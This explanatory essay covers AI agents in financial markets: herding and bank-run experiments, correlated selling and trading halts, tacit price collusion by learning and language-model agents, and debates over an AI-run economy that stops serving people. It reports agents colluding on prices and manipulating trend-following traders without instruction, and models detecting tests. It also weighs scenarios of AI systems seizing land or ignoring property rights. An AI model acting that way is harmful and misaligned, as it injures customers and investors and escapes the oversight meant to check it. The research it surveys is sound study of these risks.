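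In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues suggest remedying the unpredictability by giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy. In the experiment, the models then all reasoned the same way. Each decided to leave if its reading fell below a threshold, and expected the others to do the same. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left, but now the split came from their different readings. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik said that language models are the safer choice for anyone who mainly wants stability.

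The experiment compared both kinds of AI with economic theory, not with people in the same game. That is a demanding standard, since real depositors have run on sound banks. The language models made a single decision with no memory of earlier losses. An agent managing a real fund might have a record of last year's default, or its developer might train it further on its trading results, and either could give it some of the Q-learning investors' caution.

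### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested language models on an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 financial professionals. Participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Before trading, each participant sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time.

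In the first version, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so participants should always follow their own signal. The professionals did so in 45.7% of decisions and the AI agents in 61%, an average across four models that ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3. In the second version, the price responds more slowly to trades, and copying the crowd is sometimes profitable. There, the AI agents followed their own signal in 97% of decisions, against 51% for the professionals, and the AI agents never herded in either version.

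The agents avoided herding partly by overlooking useful evidence. In one case, four of the six previous participants had bought and only one had sold. Even someone with an unfavorable signal should have valued the asset at 83, well above its price of 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked only at its signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. The agents herded in 47% of decisions when researchers told them when copying others would be profitable. A firm that trains its agents to make a profit might well teach them to herd too.

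Following a private signal stops traders from acting alike only if their signals differ. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, but a thousand agents that read the same article with the same model may all get the same signal from it. They could then all sell at once without copying anyone. Agents that do copy others cause a different problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if agents follow the crowd when their own evidence is weak, using a variety of models will not stop them from acting alike, because the correlation comes from how they interact.

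The most worrying result came when the researchers swapped the colours that signalled good and bad news. The agents did well when green meant good news and red meant bad, but after the swap Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The instructions were clear, but the model apparently couldn't set aside the colours' usual meanings. People might make this mistake too, though it is hard to imagine 32 professionals making it every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet coped with the swap, so better models may have fewer such weaknesses. But a model that behaves sensibly in ordinary tests can still have a flaw that makes all its copies fail together.

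Economists have also studied bubbles in the laboratory since the 1980s. Participants trade an asset whose average dividends they know, so they can calculate its value. They still often bid the price far above that value before it collapses. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes a similar test with language models, in which some markets contained only copies of one model and others mixed several. The models generally kept prices close to the asset's value. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders could make bubbles less likely.

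This is good evidence that language models are less excitable than people when the value is easy to work out. But bubbles usually form around assets whose value nobody can calculate that way, such as young technology companies. Hansen and Lee also cite two studies that compare language models with people. Muntoni found AI traders calmer than people, but the result changed with the models' settings and instructions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that language models' answers varied less than people's. A market of such agents could have fewer bubbles and still be more exposed to an error they all share.

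### What reduces correlated selling

Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their views using measurements of real language models. With one company serving about 80% of users, as in the chatbot market in September 2026, the agents' views were as varied as those of about two independent investors. With ten or even a hundred equally popular companies, the views would be no more varied than those of 3.5 independent investors, because the companies' models would still have much in common.

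Each AI agent forms a view, checks its client's risk and trades. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings when that client has lost more than 15%. When the agents managed 5% of the market, their trades pushed prices down by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Agents that checked risk every day and traded at once caused a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as severe as automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates.

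The number of AI companies hardly affected these falls. Agents with the same opinion mostly moved money from one share to another, which can distort the prices of particular shares but doesn't bring down the whole market. The whole market fell when many agents' risk rules required them to sell at once. This may explain why Kohli is less worried about shared models than Ross and colleagues, who simulated a market with only one asset, so any opinion the agents shared about it applied to the whole market.

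Kohli tried several remedies on the same simulated markets:

| Remedy | Change in the severe fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI companies | almost none |
| Random variation added to agents' views | up to 12% worse |
| Sales spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | 52% smaller |
| A cap on AI trading when it exceeds a fifth of daily volume | 35% smaller |
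| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked best when rules that respond to volatility caused the selling, and slower selling worked best when rules that respond to losses caused it.

Having several AI companies did help when one of them failed. False information that reached only the dominant company's agents pushed the market down by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached one company out of ten. Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper, but they did not make the low points of the slower falls in 2008 and 2022 any lower, because they sold early and bought again before the end. The simulation has no bargain hunters who anticipate the agents' trades and trade against them. Such investors could soften these falls,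 or make them worse by selling first.

If Kohli is right, much of the danger is a difference in degree. Portfolio insurers used similar rules in 1987, human managers still use them, and the same remedies would help with both human managers and AI agents. Shared models come closer to a difference in kind. Trustees who split the teachers' pensions between two human managers in different cities can be fairly sure that one person isn't making both sets of decisions. If both firms use AI agents, the agents may run on the same model, or on two models with the same blind spot, and the trustees may have no way of finding out. A supplier could also change how thousands of agents trade by updating one model overnight. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that firms use, which would be a first step towards finding out where many firms depend on the same or similar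 models.

### The Bank of England and trading halts

British officials see correlated trading by AI agents as a serious possibility that has not yet materialised. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England then saw no risk to the whole financial system from AI in markets, though it was watching for dangers including herding, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, Computer Weekly reports. Sarah Breeden rejected the charge in April 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes plans to study herding by AI agents in simulations.

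Seers (2026) reports that Breeden, in her speech at Sintra in June, warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility. She said the authorities were considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In November, Hall repeated the warning about volatility but called for no new rules, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* said that groups of agents are difficult to control.

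A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far. American exchanges adopted market-wide breakers after the 1987 crash. Now, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% threshold triggered four halts in March 2020. Anand and colleagues favour such breakers because they work without identifying whether the sellers are people or AI agents. But they act late, after investors have already lost 7%.

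A kill switch turns off particular traders and leaves the market open. British rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The American firm Knight Capital showed why in August 2012, when its faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. A switch that covered every firm's AI agents would be harder to build, because regulators would have to know which orders came from agents. It would also stop buyers along with sellers. The flash crash became worse when automated traders withdrew, so stopping every agent while prices are falling could make them fall further.

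Halts can also speed up the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the system. AI agents that had learned the thresholds could also rush to sell before a halt, and could do so faster than human investors.

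How much a pause helps also depends on what happens during it. In 1987 or 2020, people could use the time to find cash, call clients and decide that shares had become cheap. AI agents with the same data and the same risk rules may simply resume selling after 15 minutes. Their owners would need to use the pause to check for a false news story or a bad data feed, then restart the agents gradually with smaller trading limits.

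## Collusion and market manipulation by learning algorithms

Rivals can profit by acting in step, at the expense of customers or other investors. Two bakers who agree to charge more for bread have formed a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. If each baker instead stops cutting prices because the other matches every cut, customers pay just as much, but the bakers haven't agreed to anything. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

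Economists often measure it with an index:

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

Here π is the profit the rivals make, πN is what they would make by competing, and πM is what they would make if one monopolist ran them all. If competition would bring in 100 and monopoly 150, a profit of 140 gives a Δ of 40/50, or 0.8, which means the rivals have captured four-fifths of the extra profit available from not competing. Δ does not measure how large that extra profit is. If competition would still bring in 100 but monopoly only 101, a profit of 100.8 would also give 0.8.

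### How sellers learn to keep prices up

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment, in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers. In the basic market, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to make. The competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. With a thousand customers, each seller earns roughly $223 a round at the competitive price and $337 at the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to $1.60 while its rival stays at $1.93 earns $407, a gain of $70. But if both then fall back to the competitive price, it earns $114 less per round than at the monopoly price for as long as this lasts, which soon outweighs the gain.

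Like the Q-learning investors in the fund experiment, the programs started with no information about any of this and learned from their results. Each program kept a separate estimate of what each price would earn after every combination of prices in the previous round, so it could learn to respond differently to a rival's high price and to a price cut. Once a rival has learned to lower its own price in response to a cut, cutting earns less and the program's estimates for it fall.

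Calvano and colleagues' programs consistently ended up charging more than the competitive price, with Δ mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 in the two-seller market. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited number of rounds, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The result held when sellers had different costs, when there were more sellers and when demand was uncertain.

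Q-learning algorithms take a very long time to learn, and few shops could afford to charge random prices in the meantime. Language models are already trained when a firm starts using them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds. Each copy was given the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Each was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, or that the rival was also software.

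The study tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit came first, and the other included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the version that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could therefore raise prices without meaning to, through the wording of the instructions.

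One reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, which is much better evidence than the notes alone. The main result also held for GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested in February 2026. Asking the model would not have warned a merchant, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

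### Mixed markets and German petrol stations

Real rivals may buy their software from different companies, which could make it harder for the programs to predict one another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in a market with four firms, using the cheapest models from four suppliers, run with little or no reasoning. The average Δ was 0.79 in markets run entirely by Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. When each firm used a different model, the average was 0.02. But markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached 0.92, so buying from different suppliers does not guarantee competition.

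GPT's score was negative even though its average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price of 2.05. The firms lost so many customers that they made less than they would have by competing. Customers would have been better off with a successful cartel. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at every firm's opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though each was earning less than half its competitive profit. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss these cases. More capable models might well notice the mistake, but a small shop may choose a cheap model that is less capable.

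The most cited evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues studied places with two competing stations. Margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did, as Lee recounts. If the software had merely helped predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

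The evidence that the stations' software learned to collude, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did, is weaker. The researchers couldn't see how the software worked and had to infer which stations used it from changes in their pricing. Software can also raise prices without learning to punish rivals. Brown and MacKay found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all of them charge more. A slow seller gains little from a price cut that a faster rival will beat within the hour.

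### Traders who hold back

Traders collude by trading less. Suppose a share costs $100 and two speculators learn that it is worth $112. Every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $108, and each makes $16,000. If they act as a cartel, each buys only 3,000, the price rises to $106, and each makes $18,000. But each has the same temptation to cheat as the two sellers, because a speculator who buys 4,500 while the other sticks to 3,000 makes $20,250 and leaves the other with $13,500.

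*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two Q-learning programs act as speculators. The market also has traders who buy and sell at random, long-term investors who ignore news, and a market maker who sets the price. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level in two different ways, depending mainly on the amount of random trading.

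When there was little random trading and there were enough long-term investors, the programs learned to punish unexpectedly large price movements, which were a sign that somebody might have traded too much. Both programs then traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced profits for both, before returning to smaller trades. They did not react to small movements. When Dou and colleagues stopped the programs from seeing the previous price, Δ fell from about 0.75 to zero, so the collusion evidently depended on being able to detect a deviation.

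Even with a Δ of 0.75, the programs' profits were only about 10% higher than under competition, because a perfect cartel would not earn much more than competitors do. In the example, each speculator would make $16,000 under competition, $17,500 with a Δ of 0.75 and $18,000 in a perfect cartel. The price would stop at $107 instead of $108, further from the share's true value of $112, making it a slightly worse guide to that value for other investors. Long-term investors would bear much of the cost.

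When there is a lot of random trading, a program can't distinguish a price move caused by its rival's cheating from one caused by chance, so it doesn't learn to punish cheating. Profits stay high anyway, because the hot stove effect steers the programs away from large trades. After random orders have turned a large trade into a heavy loss, a program rarely tries one again. A lucky win doesn't mislead it for long, because it repeats the trade and learns the true average profit. In the example, either speculator could earn more by buying 4,500 shares, but neither program learns to do so.

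Dou and colleagues call the punishing kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the timid kind "artificial stupidity". A firm with a better program could profit by trading more boldly against timid rivals. Dou and colleagues think firms would hold back, since rivals would improve their programs too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems optimistic, because high-speed traders have spent years in an expensive race to be faster than one another, although each would save money if they all stopped.

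### Programs that plan ahead

Those programs only react to what has already happened. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes later work in which the same researchers gave trading programs a way to plan several steps ahead. The simulated market now includes investors who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. When good news arrives, the speculators buy heavily together and push the price above what the share is worth. The rise attracts the trend-followers, and the speculators sell to them before the price comes back down. They can do the same in reverse after bad news.

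*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this is harder than keeping prices high. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others, so the plan tends to fail just when it should become profitable. And if a speculator defects early and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. The planning programs nevertheless learned, without communicating, linked price-triggered rules that sustained the scheme. When there was a lot of trend-following, they made prices considerably less stable.

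Traders don't need AI to exploit trend-followers. De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that rational speculators may amplify trend-followers' trades, as *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) notes. People also run "pump and dump" schemes, talking up a share and then selling it. But people who do this as a group usually have to communicate, which leaves messages for investigators to find. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, adds that if many AI traders coordinate tacitly, no single one may be large enough to stand out as the manipulator.

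The planning model lends some support to a warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which said in April 2025 that AI models might learn that they make more money when markets are under stress, and so act to make stress more likely. Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, had described a similar danger a year earlier in his speech *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024). He imagined a program that studies other traders' buying and selling instead of what assets are worth. If it predicts that other investors will have to sell an asset that is already cheap, it sells too, driving the price down further. Hall said he had seen nothing like this in the market.

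Such a program will cause trouble without being told to if trouble is profitable and the program can see far enough ahead. However, the simulation had few speculators, and their victims chased every trend predictably, whereas real investors who kept losing money this way might stop. People also profit from stress that they help to cause. In 1992 George Soros's fund sold huge amounts of sterling, expecting Britain to abandon its fixed exchange rate, and the selling helped to force Britain to do so. Unlike Soros, the managers of a firm that uses a planning program may know that the firm is doing well without knowing what the program is betting on.

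### What people manage without talking

People can also collude tacitly, but it gets harder as their number grows. In laboratory markets, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) found that two sellers sometimes colluded and four almost never did. That makes Lee's results for four Claude or four Gemini firms striking, though the comparison is loose because the human sellers chose how much to produce and the models chose prices.

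The economist Tobias Werner put people and Q-learning programs in the same market and found that replacing people with programs could make it more collusive. With two sellers, prices tended to rise as more sellers used programs. With three, the programs weakened competition only if most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner also had people and programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Much the same conditions encouraged cooperation in both groups, but the programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky. Programs seem to be better than people at colluding in some markets, but these studies don't suggest that they are better in general.

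Human managers' skill also affects prices. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Managers with weaker skills overestimated what they would gain by undercutting, started more price wars and earned less. Software that gave every shop the judgement of a skilled manager could therefore raise prices even if it did only what a person could do.

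Members of well-known cartels have had to talk a lot to coordinate. In the 1990s, the main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, met in hotels to fix prices and divide up sales. They also exchanged sales figures to check on one another. An executive helped the FBI secretly film some of the meetings, and one producer, Archer Daniels Midland, paid a $100 million fine.

A case from the Nasdaq stock market is less clear-cut. In 1994 Christie and Schultz reported that dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers might have been following a convention, though the US Justice Department later found that some had phoned to complain to colleagues who broke it.

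These cases probably make communication seem more necessary for collusion than it is. Investigators look for communication because the law requires proof of it, so sellers who collude without communicating rarely end up in court. According to *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), the prevailing view is that people would struggle to sustain collusion without explicit coordination. Laboratory evidence supports this view for markets with several sellers, but much less clearly for markets with two.

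### The case for doubt

Sceptics argue that the programs in these experiments take far too long to learn. Dou and colleagues' speculators took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies, or about eight months to nearly 1,600 years at one period a second. Part of the delay came from a strict test, which required every program's strategy to stay the same for a million periods in a row. A firm could also train its program in a simulator, and the researchers ran each set of 1,000 simulations in six hours or less. But the firm would have to guess how its rivals behave, and a program that has learned to collude with simulated rivals may do badly against real ones.

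Fish and colleagues' experiment is the best reply to this objection, because language models began colluding within 300 rounds with no special training. There is also growing evidence that firms will use AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues report that AI jobs' share of all pricing jobs has risen more than tenfold since 2010, and that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

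Another objection is that small changes make the collusion disappear. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that Q-learning sellers may collude because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to try more prices makes the market more competitive. Lee's four different models barely colluded on average. But Fish and colleagues' results held despite changes in demand, differences between the firms and a mixture of pricing agents. Fragility is also only partly reassuring, because if experiments with lower prices cost money and a program already earns high profits, its owner has little reason to make it experiment more.

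AI could also help buyers, because an agent that checks every shop in seconds makes it harder for any of them to overcharge. Hadfield and Koh discuss models in which AI shoppers intensify competition, including one by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser deliberately biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. In some markets, these benefits could well outweigh the effects of collusion. But the information that lets shoppers find a bargain also lets rivals spot a price cut. If they match it within seconds, the seller that made it will win few extra customers and may not cut its price again.

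The evidence for collusion is weaker for AI traders than for AI sellers. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which real traders use which algorithms. He still considers the simulations credible because AI agents, unlike people, can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learning program, but some language models do detect that they are being tested. The simulated market in the collusion experiments also differed from a real one. Its two speculators used identical programs with identical settings, while a real market has many more informed traders, who use different methods.

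### High prices without an agreement

Firms have long used tacit collusion to keep prices high. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, for example, can match prices by reading each other's signs. In American law, that alone doesn't make them a cartel, because the main rule against cartels requires an agreement. This is tolerable as long as it is fairly rare, and it would be hard to order a station owner to ignore the prices across the road.

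If AI agents could reliably collude in markets with four or more sellers, where people usually fail, collusion would harm customers more often, which is a difference in degree. It would also differ in kind from most human cartels, because the usual remedy would no longer work. Antitrust investigators rely on cartels having to communicate, and these agents would leave no meetings or telephone calls to trace. So far, the evidence for such collusion comes mainly from experiments. The vending-machine agents that emailed one another to propose minimum prices are a much easier problem, because they left the sort of evidence that investigators already know how to use.

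The financial writer Aaron Brown argues in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion means a secret agreement, so it makes no sense to speak of collusion without agreement or intent. This is a fair point about blame. Two firms that each bought sensible software and told it to make money have not obviously done anything wrong, and timid traders aren't even pursuing a strategy. But the harm to other people is the same whatever we call it. Abada and colleagues, whose definition Fish and colleagues adopt, call it algorithmic collusion whenever learning algorithms produce outcomes above the competitive level without being designed to.

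Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for the outcome and requiring them to show that they did not collude. No one would need to prove an agreement, but courts would have to distinguish collusion from other causes of high profits, such as a better product or a shortage. They would also have to decide which firm to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to pull prices up, while DeepSeek priced slightly lower and took more of the profit. In such a market, a penalty for raising prices would fall mainly on a firm that gained little from doing so.

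Regulators could instead make it harder for agents to punish one another. Brunnermeier proposes that exchanges execute orders in batches at random times and publish less detailed data. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, hiding past prices eliminated collusion that relied on punishment. But it would probably do little about timid traders, who don't watch for cheating, and it would also deprive ordinary investors of useful information.

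Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested language models that controlled how much two competing firms produced. Lee reports that telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but a system of enforcement from outside the models did.

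## Whether an economy run by AI could stop serving people

Some writers fear that AI agents could build an economy that needs no human customers, whereas even a cartel that overcharges its customers depends on them. In such an economy, mines and factories would keep multiplying while less and less of their output reached people. Nobody has observed this, so the argument that it could happen rests on thought experiments, mathematical models and comparisons with history.

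### A battery company without people

The essayist Scott Alexander called this an ascended economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves people's lives, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money or the batteries for some other reason.

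Alexander then removes these people one by one. A program that designs batteries replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and an algorithm replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm then buys the shares. Finally, the company stops supplying carmakers and instead sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold only to one another. Alexander calls this economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". It could build mines, railways and perhaps spacecraft, and the statistics would show rapid growth.

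The early steps are easier to believe than the later ones. Firms have been replacing workers with machines for more than two centuries, and AI agents have started to do a manager's job in Andon Labs' shops. But companies dismiss workers to enrich their shareholders, and they have no similar reason to get rid of their shareholders or customers.

### The steel and robot loop

Alexander suggested that two firms might accidentally become each other's customers. One buys steel and makes mining robots, which it sells for money or more steel. The other buys mining robots and produces steel, which it sells for money or more robots. The two could keep trading and growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

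Suppose building a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel, and each robot mines enough ore to make 3 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then supplies the steel for 1.5 new ones, so the number of robots grows by half each generation. After 20 generations, 100 robots would become more than 330,000.

Suppose there are two such loops. The owners of the first withdraw 10% of the steel each cycle to make cars and kitchen sinks, which leaves 2.7 tonnes per robot, so the loop grows by a factor of 1.35. The owners of the second withdraw nothing. If the loops start at the same size, the second is (1.5/1.35)²⁰, or about 8, times as large as the first after 20 cycles. More productive robots wouldn't change that ratio, which depends only on the 10%. If the second loop instead starts with 1% of all the robots, it has about 8% after 20 cycles and more than half after 44.

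An economy run by AI could stop serving people without anyone intending it. AI-run firms that traded only with one another and reinvested everything they earned would outgrow firms that passed some of their earnings on to people. People who save all their money eventually die, and their heirs usually spend some of it, but a firm run by software could keep reinvesting until somebody stopped it.

The calculation assumes that ore is free and unlimited and that no government taxes the robots. It also treats a firm that pays out nothing as lost to its owners, which is often wrong. Amazon paid no dividend in its first 25 years as a public company, but its shareholders could still make money by selling shares that had risen in value. Buyers wanted the shares because they expected that somebody could eventually take money out of the company. A loop therefore stops serving people only if nobody can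 ever take money out of it.

### Why firms should trace back to people

Alexander had doubts about the loop. He reasoned that the first companies must have sold things to people, because there were no other buyers. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on, so every firm should serve human demand, directly or indirectly. A rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but would have little reason to. A loop could also arise by accident, and his example was the Amazon booksellers' runaway price for a book about flies. He thought investment should also trace back to people, the "stockholders of last resort", however many funds own other funds, but he asked his readers whether this was right.

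Alexander was more worried about long chains of firms. If each firm serves the next one slightly imperfectly, a firm a hundred layers from any human buyer may be doing something no human wants. If every layer preserves 99% of what the buyer wanted, a hundred layers preserve 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per layer, they preserve about 90%. His example from the human economy was a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in prices, and he couldn't say whose needs that served.

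The errors multiply like this only if nobody corrects them along the way. A firm that makes the wrong kind of battery loses orders, which gives it a reason to change. Markets correct mistakes that buyers notice and care about, but they are much worse at correcting mistakes that make money for both the firm selling and the firm buying. A human manager in the middle of the chain might still ask what the platforms were for. An AI agent in the same job might do the same, but only if its training had given it some reason to care.

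Alexander also imagined a philanthropist setting up an automated charity to fund mathematics research. He thought it would do little harm, because if it held 0.1% of the money it would have only 0.1% of the influence. But if the charity reinvested everything while everyone else withdrew 10% in each cycle of the loop, and all investments earned the same return, it would own more than half of everything after 66 cycles. American law already limits this kind of hoarding by making most private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year. A similar rule could apply to automated funds, so this part of the problem differs in degree from the one posed by foundations that people run.

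People might also lose influence as investors. Workers supply savings as well as labour, and a company that needs those savings has to offer something in return. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which automation can pay for its own growth without workers' savings. If automated industry needs 20 billion of investment a year and its profits supply 12 billion, it needs the other 8 billion from outside. Once its profits supply all 20 billion, it no longer has to offer workers a return on their savings. A highly automated economy may not have reached this point, because breakaway depends on who pays for investment, not on how advanced the machines are. Existing shareholders would still own the profits, so breakaway weakens people who live on wages much more than people who already own shares.

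### Murphy's reply from property and interest

The economist Robert Murphy answered Alexander a few weeks later in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by FEE, an American free-market organisation. He first objected to the loop itself. Real production always wastes something, so a robot and a unit of steel can't go on reproducing each other perfectly. And if the two always exchanged one for one, the industry would earn no return. Steel delivered in 30 years would have to be worth as much as steel today, but interest rates are generally positive over the long run, so people value goods now more than the same goods later.

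Murphy called these points quibbles, and they apply only to a loop that doesn't grow. In the numerical example, the robots take in new ore and presumably energy, so the loop isn't sealed. It also earns a 50% return in steel each cycle, far more than any ordinary rate of interest. Investors would be eager to fund such a loop. Their money would make it more likely to grow but would also give people a claim on its output.

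His main objection is that robots can't multiply without human approval if people own the ore. Suppose the mine's owners charge 1 tonne of steel for every 3 that a robot produces. The remaining 2 tonnes are just enough to replace the robot, so the number of robots stops growing and the owners collect the entire surplus. If robot firms compete for a limited number of mines, they may well bid the charge up to about that level. A firm that pays its shareholders nothing can offer the full tonne, so it outbids a firm that pays out 0.3 tonnes per robot and can offer only 0.7. The winning firm's surplus steel then goes to the people who own the mine.

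This reply is strong as long as people keep the mines. In the comments on Murphy's blog post *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reader asked what would stop efficient robots from buying all the land and raw materials they needed. Murphy answered that somebody would first have to choose to let robots stop taking orders and act for themselves, so it wouldn't happen by accident. But it could also happen through many smaller choices. A thousand families could each sell a mine for a good price and spend the money over a lifetime, without any of them deciding that people should own no mines.

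The same reader asked what would happen if robots ignored property rights. Murphy said that a robot might go mad and kill everyone, but that this wouldn't be an ascended economy. That is a fair definition, but his reply still depends on someone enforcing the rights. A claim to a mine is usually an entry in an official register, which does little to protect the owner if the police and courts won't act on it. The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would keep to the present system only if they would lose more than they gained by switching to another. One alternative would be a system in which only AI systems could own things.

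Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful, even about an AI system that is vastly more capable than people and gives their welfare no weight. Thompson argues that the system will trade if governments can punish theft. If they can't, but people can move to a rival system's territory, it will limit what it takes so that they stay. If people have nowhere to go, a patient system will still leave them enough to keep producing. Suppose people make 100 a year but would make nothing more if the system took everything. The system could take 100 once or 60 every year, and it does better with 60 every year unless it values next year's goods at less than 40% of this year's. If the system has no long-term stake in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only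 if the system is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor leave.

Most of these protections assume that people make something of value to the system that it can't get more cheaply elsewhere. A feudal lord who starved his peasants lost his harvest, but an AI system with robots that did the work better than people might lose nothing by letting them starve, and might gain by taking their land.

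### Whether someone has to be satisfied

Murphy also drew on a broader claim from the Austrian school of economics. Carl Menger, its founder, explained in 1871 that goods get their value from the people who want them. What drinkers will pay for wine determines the price of a vineyard, not the reverse. Ludwig von Mises treated consumers as the real rulers of a market economy. On this view, every firm has to make a profit, so even an automated firm ultimately has to satisfy somebody's wishes, and production that satisfies nobody makes no economic sense.

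Murphy preferred "customers" to "consumers" because charities buy things for purposes other than their own enjoyment. The theory is that customers' aims guide production, and the broader word makes it more accurate but less reassuring, because a customer doesn't have to be human. An AI agent with money and a goal can bid for steel just as a charity can bid for blankets. If the agent wants more robots, steel becomes valuable because it is needed to make them, as Menger's theory predicts.

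*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes designing a fully automated economy to serve people by having it aim to increase what they buy, with each good weighted by its price. Goods that firms use only to make other goods wouldn't count, so using robots to make steel and steel to make more robots would add nothing to the total until somebody bought a car or a sink. But weighting goods by price gives people influence in proportion to what they can spend, so a person with no income would have none, even if the system worked as intended.

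### Machines that copy their own software

An economy could also stop serving people even if no machine has a goal of its own. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which firms use hardware and a limited supply of electricity to produce output, which can become either new hardware or consumer goods. When people run the firms and decide how to divide the output, competition maximizes consumption even though everyone is self-interested.

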